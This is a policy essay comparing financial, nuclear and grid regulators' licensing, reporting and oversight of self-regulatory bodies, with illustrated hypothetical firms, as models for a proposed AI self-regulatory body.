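Suppose Calder, an invented financial group with a clean record, owns a US brokerage, a US futures firm and a UK investment firm. In December 2026 it wants to make Ellen Marsh chief executive of all three. In 2024 the SEC found that Marsh, then head of sales at another brokerage, had willfully misled customers about a fund's losses. She paid a $150,000 penalty and served a six-month suspension.

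At the brokerage, the finding of a willful violation disqualifies Marsh even though her suspension is over. Because she is a new hire, she cannot start until FINRA approves her and the SEC acknowledges the approval. Calder's clean record would help, but the firm would also have to propose someone to supervise her, which is awkward for a chief executive because most of the possible supervisors would report to her. Calder would probably have a better chance of approval if it offered her a junior job away from customers.

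If the SEC had found a violation that was not willful, and no other disqualifying event applied, Calder would not need to go through this process. FINRA could still consider the violation when judging the firm's fitness, but Marsh would not face an automatic bar.

At the futures firm, Marsh would be a principal. Her violation involved fraud and is less than ten years old, which is a ground on which the CFTC could suspend the whole firm's registration with notice but no hearing, even though the firm had done nothing wrong except hire her. But the CFTC would not use that ground if Marsh had settled with the SEC on terms that kept the settlement's findings from being the sole basis for action against her registration.

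In the UK, Calder would first have to decide whether Marsh was fit to run the firm. A recent fraud on customers would be hard to dismiss as irrelevant to the job, though she could offer evidence that she had changed. The FCA would then make its own decision. If it thought Calder had ignored the fraud or tried to hide it, it might question the firm's suitability as well as Marsh's.

Despite this scrutiny, Marsh might start sooner in the UK than at the US brokerage. UK firms can fill a senior post temporarily when a manager leaves unexpectedly. They used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. Under reforms announced in April 2026, they have 12 weeks to apply for approval, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR*. Once the firm has applied, the candidate can stay in the role until the FCA decides. If Calder's last chief executive had resigned without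 warning, Marsh could run the UK firm for months before the FCA decided whether she was fit.

### Arbitrary refusals

Phrases such as "fit and proper" and "other good cause" are vague enough that an official could use them to refuse a firm she dislikes. FINRA's rules guard against this by requiring it to explain a denial in detail and cite the standard the applicant failed to meet. If FINRA admits a firm with restrictions, it must explain how each one addresses a specific concern. An applicant that has waited 180 days for a decision can ask FINRA's board to order one, and the board can extend the deadline by no more than 90 days.

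The CFTC must offer a hearing before it refuses a firm for good cause, and the firm can appeal. The CFTC has also narrowed what counts as good cause for people who trade on an exchange floor. When the NFA judges one of these traders by their disciplinary record at the exchanges, it is supposed to look for a pattern of serious violations and significant sanctions, with at least two final cases. In the UK, the FCA publishes its criteria and says it will consider how relevant and important each matter is. An applicant can challenge a refusal before an independent tribunal.

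Most of these safeguards depend on a formal decision. BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Rejects Appeal By Failed Buyer of FINRA Broker Dealer* describes how Wilson-Davis, a brokerage, asked FINRA to approve a change of ownership and then withdrew the application. The SEC ruled that there was no decision for it to review. It said that even if a FINRA employee had asked Wilson-Davis to withdraw, the firm was free to decline. But a firm may hesitate to refuse the staff who will judge its next application.

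An appeal may also come too late to help a business that cannot operate while it waits for a decision. Hester Peirce raised a related concern as an SEC commissioner when she dissented over a FINRA rule that would let hearing officers restrict a firm's business during an appeal. She praised FINRA's attention to due process but warned that pursuing wrongdoers can destroy innocent people's livelihoods.

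### Misconduct that nobody has listed

Precise criteria are easier to apply fairly, but they tend to cover the kinds of misconduct that caused past scandals. Statutory disqualification also depends mainly on a formal event, such as a conviction or an injunction. An executive who resigns before anyone investigates her may have nothing on her record, and a harmful new practice may not yet be illegal.

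An open-ended test is easier to adapt. Since September 1, 2026, the FCA's *Non-Financial Misconduct (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) has given firms more guidance on misconduct such as bullying and harassment. According to Linklaters, the guidance also helps firms decide when a person's behavior outside work affects their fitness. Of the 79 respondents to the FCA's consultation, 95 percent wanted such guidance. The FCA could issue it without new legislation because the law already required it to judge whether people were fit and proper. Congress would probably have to amend the securities statute to make the same behavior a new ground for automatic disqualification.

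The US regimes make up for some of this by adding broader tests to their lists. The CFTC can refuse a firm for good cause, and FINRA can reject an applicant if it has information suggesting that the firm may evade the rules. Both provisions can cover conduct that legislators did not foresee, but they also bring back the risk of arbitrary refusal. The procedural safeguards matter most in these cases because the applicant could not check a list beforehand to see whether the conduct was disqualifying.

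### Removing the person but keeping the practice

When a regulator focuses on individuals, a firm can try to solve its problem by firing someone. Suppose Calder's brokerage pays its salespeople triple commission on a risky fund, and they mislead customers to sell it. FINRA bars the head of sales, and Calder replaces her with someone who has a clean record. Every control person now looks fit, but the salespeople still earn triple commission on the fund and have the same reason to mislead customers.

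One safeguard is to hold the firm responsible for poor supervision. Futures firms and brokerages can both lose their registration for it. But a futures firm has a defense if it had reasonable procedures for preventing violations, followed them, and had no reason to think anyone was ignoring them. A firm with a long compliance manual might therefore avoid blame for a bonus plan that encouraged employees to break the rules.

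Restrictions can also remain in force after the people who made them necessary have left. If FINRA had admitted the brokerage on condition that it not sell complex funds, the restriction would bind the firm and any new owners until FINRA lifted it or the SEC stayed it, even if the firm replaced its head of sales.

The FCA's suitability test addresses the problem most directly, because it covers how a firm manages its business as well as who runs it. Officials can consider whether the firm checks that its employees follow the rules and whether its hiring policies favor honest people. They could conclude that Calder was unsuitable even if its new head of sales was blameless. But they would first have to read the bonus plan and understand the fund well enough to see why paying triple commission on it was dangerous.

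## Filings and reviews after a license is granted

Calder's regulators could act on its bonus plan only if they found out about it. To keep up with changes at a firm, regulators make license holders report certain events, ask permission for major changes and undergo regular reviews. FINRA also calculates each year which brokerages have unusually bad records and can restrict them without first proving a new violation.

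### Reporting events

A US brokerage registers on Form BD, and its brokers register on Form U4. The firm must amend Form BD promptly when the information on it changes. FINRA's by-laws give the firm 30 days to update a broker's Form U4 after it learns of a new fact, but only 10 days after an event that disqualifies the broker. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file Form U5, which gives the reason for the departure.

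FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements* also requires a firm to report certain events within 30 calendar days of when it knew, or should have known, about them. These include an employee's indictment for a felony, a written complaint that accuses her of theft or forgery, and a customer's claim that she settles for more than $15,000. The threshold is $25,000 for claims against the firm itself. The firm must also report any employee it disciplines with a suspension, a dismissal, or a fine of more than $2,500.

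The reporting deadline runs from when a firm knew or should have known of an event, so a firm can't extend it by ignoring information. If a court notice about an employee's indictment arrives in March and no one opens it until June, the firm's report will probably be late.

A firm must also report violations it finds itself, within 30 days of when it concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that they occurred. Every quarter it sends FINRA statistics on the written complaints it received. If complaints at one firm rose from four to 40 in three months, FINRA could question the firm before any customer won a case.

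Thirty days would be far too long to wait for a report of an emergency at a nuclear power plant. Under the rules in 2025, US operators had to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency. They had four hours to report the emergency shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours to report some less urgent problems, such as serious damage to one of the plant's main safety barriers. For most of these events, they also had to send the NRC a written report within 60 days. President Trump ordered the agency in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations, so some details may have changed since.

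The first call lets the NRC prepare for an accident, and the written report explains what caused the event. New York's AI law also has a short deadline of 72 hours, but it does not require a second report.

### Permission before a change

Some changes require an application for approval, not just a report afterwards. FINRA's *1017. Application for Approval of Change in Ownership, Control, or Business Operations* requires a brokerage to apply for approval to merge with or buy another member, or to transfer at least 25 percent of its assets or a business that brings in a comparable share of its earnings. Some exceptions apply to members of the New York Stock Exchange. A brokerage must also apply when a single owner will hold 25 percent or more of it, or when it plans a material change in its business, such as underwriting securities for the first time.

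FINRA judges the application by the same standards it uses to admit new members, so a buyer with a bad record can cause a firm to fail standards it met years earlier.

Suppose Calder sells 30 percent of its brokerage to a private fund. The brokerage must apply to FINRA at least 30 days before the sale. According to FINRA's *Changes of Ownership or Control*, a firm can complete a change of ownership before FINRA decides, although FINRA may impose restrictions in the meantime. If FINRA rejects the application or the firm withdraws it, the new owner may not conduct business and the parties must unwind the deal. By contrast, a firm ordinarily has to wait for approval before making a material change in its business.

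If a fund bought 24 percent of Calder's brokerage, the brokerage would have to name the fund on Form BD, which lists owners of 5 percent or more, but it would not have to ask permission.

FINRA partly closed this gap with a test based on the newcomer's record, which took effect in September 2021, according to the SEC. The test applies when someone who wants to become an owner, control person, principal or registered broker of a firm has had, in the past five years, either a final criminal matter or at least two "specified risk events". These events include certain payments to customers who brought claims. The firm must consult FINRA, which decides whether a full application is necessary. A firm would therefore have to consult FINRA about a new 10 percent shareholder with a recent fraud conviction.

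The NRC is stricter about ownership. Nobody may transfer a reactor's license, either directly or by selling control of the company that holds it, without the NRC's prior written consent. The buyer has to show that it has the skill and money to run the plant. The rules may differ partly because a bad sale is easier to reverse at a brokerage, where an investor can give back its shares. A reactor still needs trained operators every day, even if its new owner runs short of money.

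### Changes a nuclear plant can make alone

Nuclear plant operators are always replacing parts and revising procedures, and the NRC could not review every change in advance. Section 50.59 of its regulations, as it stood in 2025, let operators make some changes without permission.

The operator compares each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis, which describes the plant and how it would behave in an accident. It needs the NRC's approval if the change would make an accident more than minimally more frequent, create the possibility of a new type of accident, meet any of several similar tests, or alter the technical specifications in its license. Otherwise, the operator can make the change without approval, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why. It also sends the NRC a summary of these changes at least every two years.

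Suppose engineers at a nuclear plant want to replace a cooling pump with a newer model. If the new pump moves as much water and is just as reliable, they can record their reasoning and install it. If it takes several seconds longer to start, they have to work out what the delay would do in an accident, and they may then need to ask the NRC before installing it.

FINRA's 25 percent threshold is easier to apply, since anyone can check who owns how many shares. But a shareholder with 20 percent may dominate a firm whose other owners are scattered and passive. The nuclear test is based on the effect of a change instead of its size, so it can catch a small change with serious consequences. The drawback is that the plant's own engineers apply it, often while their managers are waiting to restart the reactor. An inspector may later disagree with their evaluation, but by then the plant is already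 operating with the change.

### Reviews on a schedule

Event reports and applications will not reveal a slow decline that nobody at the firm recognizes as an event. Regulators therefore also review some firms at regular intervals.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, collects reports from audit firms and inspects them. Every registered firm files an annual report by June 30, covering the year to March 31, and a special report within 30 days of certain events, such as some criminal charges against the firm. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer.

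Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, examine the work behind them, and assess the firm's system of quality control. They might find that an auditor accepted a company's estimate of its unsold stock without checking the warehouse. The auditor's annual report would not have mentioned this, because the auditor thought the work was good enough.

The three-year cycle saves money but leaves long gaps between inspections. If inspectors visited a small firm in February 2024 and its best partners left that summer, the PCAOB might not look at the firm's audits again until early 2027.

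UK financial firms must review and certify their less senior staff themselves each year. The requirement covers many employees who could seriously harm customers. If a firm decides not to renew a certificate, it must give the employee its reasons in writing.

The UK government began reforming these rules in July 2025. The Treasury proposed removing the annual certificate from the statute so that regulators could replace it with more flexible rules of their own. Removing it requires legislation, unlike the changes for senior managers that the regulators announced in April 2026.

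### Finding the worst brokerages

A review may reveal that a firm is dangerous before there is enough evidence to punish it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) gives FINRA's account of this problem. FINRA's examiners could identify failures but could not make a firm limit its business unless FINRA brought an enforcement action, which required a violation. By then, customers had often lost money. An appeal could delay many penalties, and some firms left the industry before paying.

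FINRA acknowledged that the limits on its examiners protected firms from arbitrary demands. It responded with Rule 4111, which took effect in January 2022. Under the rule, FINRA uses published numerical thresholds to select firms for closer review and can restrict those it still considers risky.

The calculation covers six measures, each divided by the number of people registered with the firm at any time in the past year. Suppose Harbor Lane, an invented brokerage, had 40. FINRA's *Rule 4111 Compliance Tool Glossary* gives the thresholds for firms with 20 to 50 registered people:

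| Measure | Harbor Lane's count | Count divided by 40 | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved cases against its brokers | 9 | 0.225 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Pending cases against its brokers | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Departures after allegations, and internal reviews, at its brokers' earlier firms | 3 | 0.075 | 0.10 | No |
| Resolved cases against the firm | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| Pending cases against the firm | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | No |
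| Brokers from expelled firms | 7 | 0.175 | 0.15 | Yes |

Resolved cases are those that ended in the past five years. They include criminal convictions, regulatory sanctions and arbitration awards to customers. The last row counts brokers who spent at least a year at a firm that FINRA has expelled at any time, and who left that firm within the past five years.

A firm goes on to the next stage if it reaches at least two thresholds, including one for resolved cases or brokers from expelled firms, and has at least two events of the kinds in the first five rows. Pending accusations alone are therefore never enough. Harbor Lane reaches two thresholds of the right kind and has 18 events, so it qualifies for review.

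The thresholds vary with a firm's size. A firm with four registered people reaches its threshold of 0.50 with two resolved cases against its brokers, while a firm with 500 needs 50 cases to reach its threshold of 0.10. FINRA set the thresholds to identify firms with far worse records than others of similar size. They stay the same each year unless FINRA amends the rule, so if every brokerage improved, none would meet them.

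### From a bad score to a restriction

Before FINRA decides whether to restrict a firm with a bad score, its staff check whether the calculation was misleading, perhaps because it counted one customer's dispute twice or included cases unrelated to sales. They also consider whether the firm has already fixed the problem.

If FINRA's staff remain concerned, a firm that has met the criteria for the first time can dismiss people within 30 business days so that it no longer meets them. It may not rehire those people in any job for a year. FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that dismissals lower the counts but not the number of people by which FINRA divides them.

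Harbor Lane could therefore dismiss two of its seven brokers who came from expelled firms. The last measure would fall to 5 divided by 40, or 0.125, leaving the firm above only one threshold. Dismissing one would not be enough, because 6 divided by 40 is exactly the threshold of 0.15, and equaling a threshold counts as reaching it. The firm could keep every broker with a resolved case against him, and the two it dismissed could look for work at another brokerage.

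Harbor Lane could also have avoided the review by hiring six brokers with clean records before the annual evaluation date, which was June 1 in the rule's first years. Nine cases divided by 46 people is about 0.196, just below the threshold. FINRA does not accept new hires as a remedy once the review has begun, but it generally sends firms three interim calculations during the year so they can see whether they are near the threshold. These warnings give a firm time to improve its supervision, but also time to lower its ratio by hiring.

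If Harbor Lane did neither, it would meet with FINRA's staff, who would start by presuming that it should become a "Restricted Firm" and deposit the largest amount they had calculated. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* (2021) explains that this amount should be large enough to change the firm's behavior, but not so large that it alone would put the firm out of business. The staff consider the firm's revenue and capital, its disciplinary record, and any arbitration awards that it or its brokers have not paid. The firm can argue for a smaller deposit by showing that the full amount would cause it serious financial hardship, or it can propose other restrictions that would protect customers just as well.

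Suppose the staff settle on a deposit of $400,000. Harbor Lane must put the money in a separate account within 15 days, unless it has good reason to take longer, and cannot withdraw it without FINRA's consent. The deposit no longer counts toward the capital the firm must hold to stay in business. FINRA could also add restrictions, such as a ban on opening new accounts or selling certain products, or require an independent audit of the firm's compliance.

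Harbor Lane would have seven days to request a hearing. The restrictions would apply in the meantime. On a first designation, though, it would have to deposit only 25 percent of the required sum or of its average excess capital over the previous year, whichever was less. If its excess capital averaged $600,000, it would deposit $100,000 while it waited. The hearing officer could uphold the requirements, cancel them or send the case back to the staff, but could not rewrite them.

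If Harbor Lane ignored the restrictions, FINRA could give it seven days' notice of suspension or cancel its membership, subject to a hearing. Rule 4111 thus provides for several steps before a firm loses its license. FINRA can also keep the deposit after a firm leaves the industry. FINRA's *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations* creates a presumption against releasing the deposit while the firm owes money to customers who won arbitration cases, unless the firm is a former member that commits to using the deposit to pay them.

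The rule seems to have changed how some brokerages hire, but it is less clear whether FINRA has used it to restrict any firms. Rozen (2024) reported in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* that some firms had dismissed brokers with bad records to stay below the thresholds. In early 2024, a consulting firm checked FINRA's public records on nearly 3,400 active brokerages and 12,500 inactive ones and found no Restricted Firms. FINRA would not say whether it had designated any.

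Lawyers for the brokerages told Rozen that their clients had done everything they could to avoid the label. Lawyers for investors blamed FINRA for moving too slowly. Either or both could explain an empty list. Firms could also have dismissed just enough people to pass and still supervised the rest as badly as before.

### Late filings, trivial reports and routine reviews

A weakness of both event reports and applications for approval is that the regulator usually learns about a change from the firm that made it. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failing to Obtain Approvals* describes a brokerage that twice let one owner acquire more than 25 percent of the firm without applying for approval. It applied five years after the first change and more than a year after the second. FINRA censured the firm and fined it about $15,000, or roughly $3,000 for each year the first application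 was late. A fine that small might not persuade a firm to apply if it expected FINRA to reject the buyer.

A firm could honestly file a report that leaves out the most important event of the year because it does not know about the event. FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* lists problems its examiners have found that could lead to this. Some employees did not tell their firms about customer complaints and court judgments because they did not know they had to. Some firms did not regularly check their employees' email.

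A second source of information helps catch these mistakes. When a broker changes jobs, for example, the old firm files a Form U5 giving the reason he left, and the new firm files a Form U4 with the broker's own account of his history. FINRA can compare the two forms, but it has less to compare when a firm reports on its own internal controls.

Firms that fear punishment for missing a report can also file too many. A cautious compliance officer might report every typing error, and officials could then overlook a serious warning among hundreds of harmless ones. FINRA therefore expects a firm to report its own violation only if the effects are, or could be, widespread, or if a material failure of its systems affected many customers, caused multiple errors or involved a lot of money. A brokerage that overcharged one customer by $12 could refund her without reporting the error, but it would have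 to report faulty software that overcharged 4,000 customers by $12 each.

Other limits exclude duplicate reports and minor matters. A firm need not report most events again if it has disclosed them properly on Form U4 or U5. It must report a settlement with another regulator even if it did not admit wrongdoing, but it can leave out an informal warning letter. A firm could also use any of these limits as an excuse not to report. The brokerage with the faulty software, for example, might treat its 4,000 small errors as isolated and leave them out.

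Scheduled reviews happen whether or not anyone decides that an event is worth reporting, but they can become routine. A UK manager who has to certify 60 people every January may be tempted to copy last year's answers, especially if nobody has ever failed. Rule 4111 carries a similar risk because a Restricted Firm that still meets the criteria a year later keeps the same obligations unless the firm or FINRA's staff request a new meeting within seven days. This saves effort when nothing has changed, but the old restrictions may not suit the firm's current problems.

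PCAOB inspectors choose which files to read, so a firm can't satisfy them with a copied form as easily as it can meet the UK certificate requirement. However, inspections cost more and happen less often at small firms. A regulator could reduce the cost by letting firms certify themselves and then checking a random sample of the certificates.

### What the public can see

Customers can look up a brokerage or a broker on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free online database. It shows much of the information from the registration forms, including many disciplinary actions. FINRA does not publish the reports that firms file under Rule 4530, but some of the same events appear on BrokerCheck because firms must also disclose them on the registration forms.

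BrokerCheck did not at first show a firm's status under Rule 4111. In 2022 FINRA proposed adding it, and the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 8312* (2023) allowed the change. According to FINRA's response to comments, Cetera, a brokerage group, objected that the label would carry an "immediate stigma" and make a restricted firm more likely to fail. Lawyers for investors supported the change, and FINRA agreed with them that it would protect the public. The label appears only while the restriction lasts.

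Cetera's objection has some merit. Rule 4111 is supposed to change a firm's behavior without closing it, and a public warning could drive away the customers the firm needs to survive. But a customer deciding where to put her savings would want to know that FINRA considers a firm dangerous enough to restrict.

The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports but withholds criticisms of a firm's quality control for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, the criticisms stay secret. The threat of publicity gives the firm a strong reason to cooperate, but a company choosing an auditor during those months cannot see everything the inspectors found. The NRC is more open and routinely posts operators' event notifications online. In the UK, the public can look up many certified employees on an official register, but not the assessments behind their certificates.

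Publication also lets outsiders check on the regulator. The consultants could look for Restricted Firms only because BrokerCheck was open to everyone. But FINRA shows each firm its annual calculations under Rule 4111 through a private system and doesn't publish them. The consultants could establish that no firm carried the label, but they couldn't tell how many had met the criteria, how many had dismissed brokers to get below the thresholds, or how many FINRA's staff had decided not to restrict.

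## How an agency delegates to a self-regulatory body and supervises it

The SEC can read FINRA's records, rewrite its rules and remove its officers, while the public can check FINRA only against what it publishes. Two other US agencies oversee private bodies similarly. The CFTC supervises the National Futures Association (NFA), which registers futures firms. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the rules that keep the power grid stable. The agencies differ in how much authority they have delegated and in what happens when the private body does its job badly or slowly.

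### The SEC and FINRA

FINRA must itself be registered. An association of brokerages applies for this registration under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, and the SEC can suspend the registration for up to 12 months or revoke it.

Like Rule 3240, on loans between brokers and customers, most FINRA rules take effect only when the SEC approves them or misses its deadline. Under exceptions in the U.S. Code, a change in FINRA's fees or a new interpretation of an existing rule takes effect on the day FINRA files it. The SEC can also let a rule take effect immediately if investors need protection. In each case, the SEC has 60 days from the filing to suspend the change while it decides whether to disapprove it.

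The SEC can also change FINRA's rules without waiting for FINRA to propose a change. It must publish the new text with its reasons and let people object in person as well as in writing. The amendment then counts as FINRA's rule, not the SEC's. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power, but the threat of it gives FINRA a reason to act first.

Discipline also has two routes. A case normally starts with a FINRA hearing panel and can later be appealed to the SEC and then to a federal court. On appeal, the SEC can reduce a penalty that is excessive or restricts competition unnecessarily, or send the case back to FINRA. The SEC can also act without FINRA. After a hearing, it can expel a firm from FINRA for willfully breaking securities law and can revoke the firm's registration as a brokerage.

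The SEC can examine FINRA's records under Section 17 of the *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* to check whether FINRA is doing its job. It can also remove a FINRA officer or director who willfully broke the rules, willfully abused their authority or, without a reasonable excuse, failed to enforce the rules. It must hold a hearing first. Disagreement over policy, such as a director's preference for lighter regulation, is not a ground for removal.

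### The CFTC and the National Futures Association

A brokerage registers with the SEC and separately joins FINRA, but a futures firm can get its government registration from the NFA. Congress gave the CFTC the power to register futures firms, and another provision lets the CFTC require a futures association to do any of this work for the association's members and their staff. The association can refuse a registration or condition, restrict, suspend or revoke it.

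These powers include judging fitness as well as processing paperwork. Suppose the NFA suspends the registration of Calder's futures firm because it hired Ellen Marsh, the executive who had recently misled customers. Calder can ask the CFTC to review the decision. If the CFTC declines, the NFA's order counts as the CFTC's own, and Calder can appeal to a federal court.

If the CFTC takes the case, it must accept the NFA's findings of fact as long as the weight of the evidence supports them. It can still change the result, perhaps by letting the firm keep its registration on condition that Marsh has no contact with customers. The CFTC defers less to the NFA when the NFA disciplines a member for breaking its rules, because the CFTC must then find for itself that the misconduct occurred.

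The CFTC kept the power to review the NFA's approvals as well as its refusals. A firm that the NFA rejects has a reason to appeal, but if the NFA carelessly registers a dishonest firm, neither the firm nor the NFA is likely to complain. Only the CFTC can correct that kind of mistake, either on its own initiative or after someone alerts it.

The CFTC has less control over the NFA's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. An NFA rule can take effect ten days after the CFTC receives it, unless the NFA asks for approval or the CFTC decides to review it. The CFTC can strike out a rule after a hearing, but it can write its own only on certain subjects, such as membership, discipline and the choice of directors, and only if the NFA has ignored a written request to make the change. Congress limited the risk by setting some minimum standards. For example, the NFA's capital requirements cannot be weaker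 than the CFTC's.

An agency with few staff could use the same arrangement to license AI developers. The private body would investigate owners and executives, and officials would review the difficult cases. However, a developer could lose its license without a government official ever deciding whether it deserved to.

### FERC and NERC

Under the U.S. Code's section on electric reliability, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts standards for the companies that own, operate or use the main power grid. A standard takes effect only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it as just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give weight to NERC's technical expertise but judge the effect on competition for itself.

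If FERC does nothing, a proposed standard never takes effect, whereas a proposed FINRA rule takes effect if the SEC misses its deadlines. Which default is better depends on the rules already in place. A new AI body would start with none, so a slow agency could leave developers without any standards for months under FERC's system, or might let a weak standard take effect under the SEC's.

FERC cannot rewrite a standard, so it must return any standard it disapproves. It can also approve a standard and order improvements. It did this in June 2024 with a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold, which was better than the previous version but still had gaps.

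FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but for several years the industry could block the result. Under NERC's rules, a draft needed a two-thirds majority in an industry ballot to reach the board. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010) describes what happened after FERC told NERC to require companies to identify the component that limited how much power each facility could carry. For critical facilities, companies would also have to calculate how much more power could flow if that component were no longer the limit.

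The draft won 70.01 percent of the first vote. Because some opponents had submitted comments, NERC had to hold a second vote, and support fell to 57.37 percent. NERC abandoned the project and started again without the disputed requirement.

FERC ordered NERC to change its voting procedure. NERC and several trade associations objected that FERC was unlawfully trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC could propose a different solution if it worked equally well, but had to propose something.

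NERC's board can now bypass the ballot to comply with an order from FERC. In August 2024, NERC announced that the board had invoked this rule after several failed votes on how wind and solar plants should behave during grid disturbances. FERC (2025) approved the resulting standards the following July.

The board used the rule again when a revised cold-weather standard won only 44.54 percent of the vote. NERC faced a deadline of March 27, 2025, and the board sent the standard to FERC without the industry's approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*. FERC has also let the board order a standard when the usual process fails and the grid's reliability requires one, according to JD Supra's *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development*.

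AI companies may soon have to follow some of NERC's standards. A large data center can change its demand for power almost instantly, which can make the grid's voltage unstable. In March 2026, NERC promised to file standards on this problem by the end of the year. FERC's *Summaries July 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) records that on July 16 it ordered NERC to file them by December 31. FERC's chairman said the schedule NERC had proposed was "not optional," according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

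The proposal passed its final ballot by mid-October. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reported that it would cover computing facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC filed it in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). FERC also wants a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026). These standards concern data centers' electricity use, not the safety of the AI models inside them.

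NERC filed only about four months after FERC's order, but it had already been working on the problem for two years and had chosen the deadline itself. An AI body might move more slowly if its members opposed the rule the agency wanted.

Thomas would therefore combine FERC's power to demand a rule by a deadline with the SEC's power to impose its own, which the agency could use if the body's response was inadequate. FERC cannot write a missing standard itself, but the statute lets it take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce its orders. Thomas therefore goes too far in arguing that FERC cannot impose consequences for a poor response.

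To keep the agency from taking over all the drafting, Thomas would limit its edits to listed subjects, require it to give reasons and let the courts settle disputes. These limits would also slow the agency down in an emergency.

The three relationships divide the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | SEC and FINRA | CFTC and NFA | FERC and NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules? | FINRA, but the SEC can amend them | The NFA, but the CFTC can amend them on certain subjects | NERC, sometimes on FERC's orders |
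| Who approves them? | The SEC, though some take effect on filing or after a missed deadline | The CFTC if there is a review; otherwise they can take effect after ten days | FERC, in every case |
| Who decides whether a firm is fit? | FINRA for membership and the SEC for registration | The NFA, unless the CFTC steps in | Nobody in general; NERC registers companies for the role they play on the grid |
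| Who hears appeals? | The SEC, then a federal court | The CFTC, then a federal court | FERC, then a federal court |
| Who sets the budget? | FINRA, though the SEC can suspend a fee change | The NFA, which must share its dues fairly among members | NERC's board, with FERC's approval |

NERC's penalties also take effect later than FINRA's. They must wait until 31 days after NERC sends FERC the record of the case, which gives FERC time to step in first. This delay would do little harm with a fine, but it could be dangerous if an AI body wanted to restrict a model that people were already using to break into computer networks.

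### Who sits on the board

Public members hold a majority of the seats on FINRA's board. The NFA's statute requires only that people from outside the association hold at least 20 percent of the regular voting seats, or five seats on a board of 25. NERC must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, though those companies must have a fair say in choosing its directors.

Having a majority of independent directors is not enough to prevent an industry from blocking rules. NERC's board was supposed to be independent from the beginning, but the industry could still vote down a standard before the directors saw it. An AI body with a strong public majority on its board could have the same problem if member companies first had to approve its draft rules.

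Thomas's plan for elected industry governors might still give each founding company its own seat until membership reached a set number. Even after that, companies could vote together. If Northgate, the invented chatbot company, owned large stakes in two smaller developers, it might influence three votes. The law could treat companies under common control as one voter, but a large minority stake might not count as control.

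Choosing independent governors could be a bigger problem under Thomas's plan, because a majority of the industry governors could block any candidate. He thinks this veto would produce governors the industry respects, but the industry could also use it to keep out anyone strict.

On a board with seven industry governors and ten independent governors serving staggered five-year terms, two independent seats would become vacant each year. Four industry governors could refuse every candidate, leaving the board with six independent and seven industry governors after two years. Letting independent governors stay until their successors took office would prevent this.

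A board member can also become less independent after she joins. In July 2026, three policy experts discussed this danger, "composition drift," in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. For example, a professor on the board might start advising an investment fund that owns AI shares. The body would need to check for new conflicts of interest every year, much as UK financial firms check their certified staff.

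Thomas wants only the board to be able to remove its directors, to protect them from a president who can dismiss agency heads at will. This would give them more security than FINRA's directors have. But if the board stopped enforcing the rules, the agency would have to punish the whole body or enforce the rules itself, because it could not remove the directors responsible.

### Staff and judges from the industry

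Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for companies that build them. Thomas proposes that the self-regulatory body hire full-time staff who report to the board, and borrow engineers from member companies for the committees that draft technical rules. A separate committee of members' safety officers could warn the board directly about new risks, as a technical committee does at NERC.

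An engineer on loan from Northgate would know which tests the company's next model was likely to fail. She might argue for easier ones, especially if she owned Northgate shares and expected to return to her old job. Thomas would have separate staff examine the companies. She then couldn't inspect her own employer, but she could still help write the standard the inspectors applied. The body could also require engineers on loan to disclose their shares and stay out of decisions that affected their employer more than its rivals.

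Disciplinary panels raise a similar problem. At the NFA, a panel in a major case must include members from other parts of the industry, and anyone found to have committed a major violation is barred from serving for a time. This works in an industry with many kinds of firms. An AI body might have only six members, so every industry panelist in a case against Northgate would work for a competitor. Some might want to hurt Northgate, and others might go easy on it because their own companies had done the same thing. A panel made up entirely of outsiders would avoid both problems, provided its members understood the technology.

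### Rules that competitors write together

Thomas wants an antitrust exception for coordination on safety. It would let AI companies agree, for example, to delay any model that could attack hospital computers until the hospitals had fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The exception should not let companies agree on prices or divide up customers.

Safety rules that also hurt rivals are harder to judge. If a new test cost $30 million per model, testing one model would cost Northgate half a percent of its $6 billion annual revenue, but it would cost Pelican, the startup with few customers, half of its $60 million. The test might be essential, or Northgate might have supported it partly because Pelican could not afford it.

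An agency should review how the self-regulatory body's standards affect competition, even if it trusts the body's engineers on everything else. FERC already has to do this with NERC's standards. An AI agency could also ask whether a cheaper test would catch the same danger, or whether the body could pay for small companies' tests.

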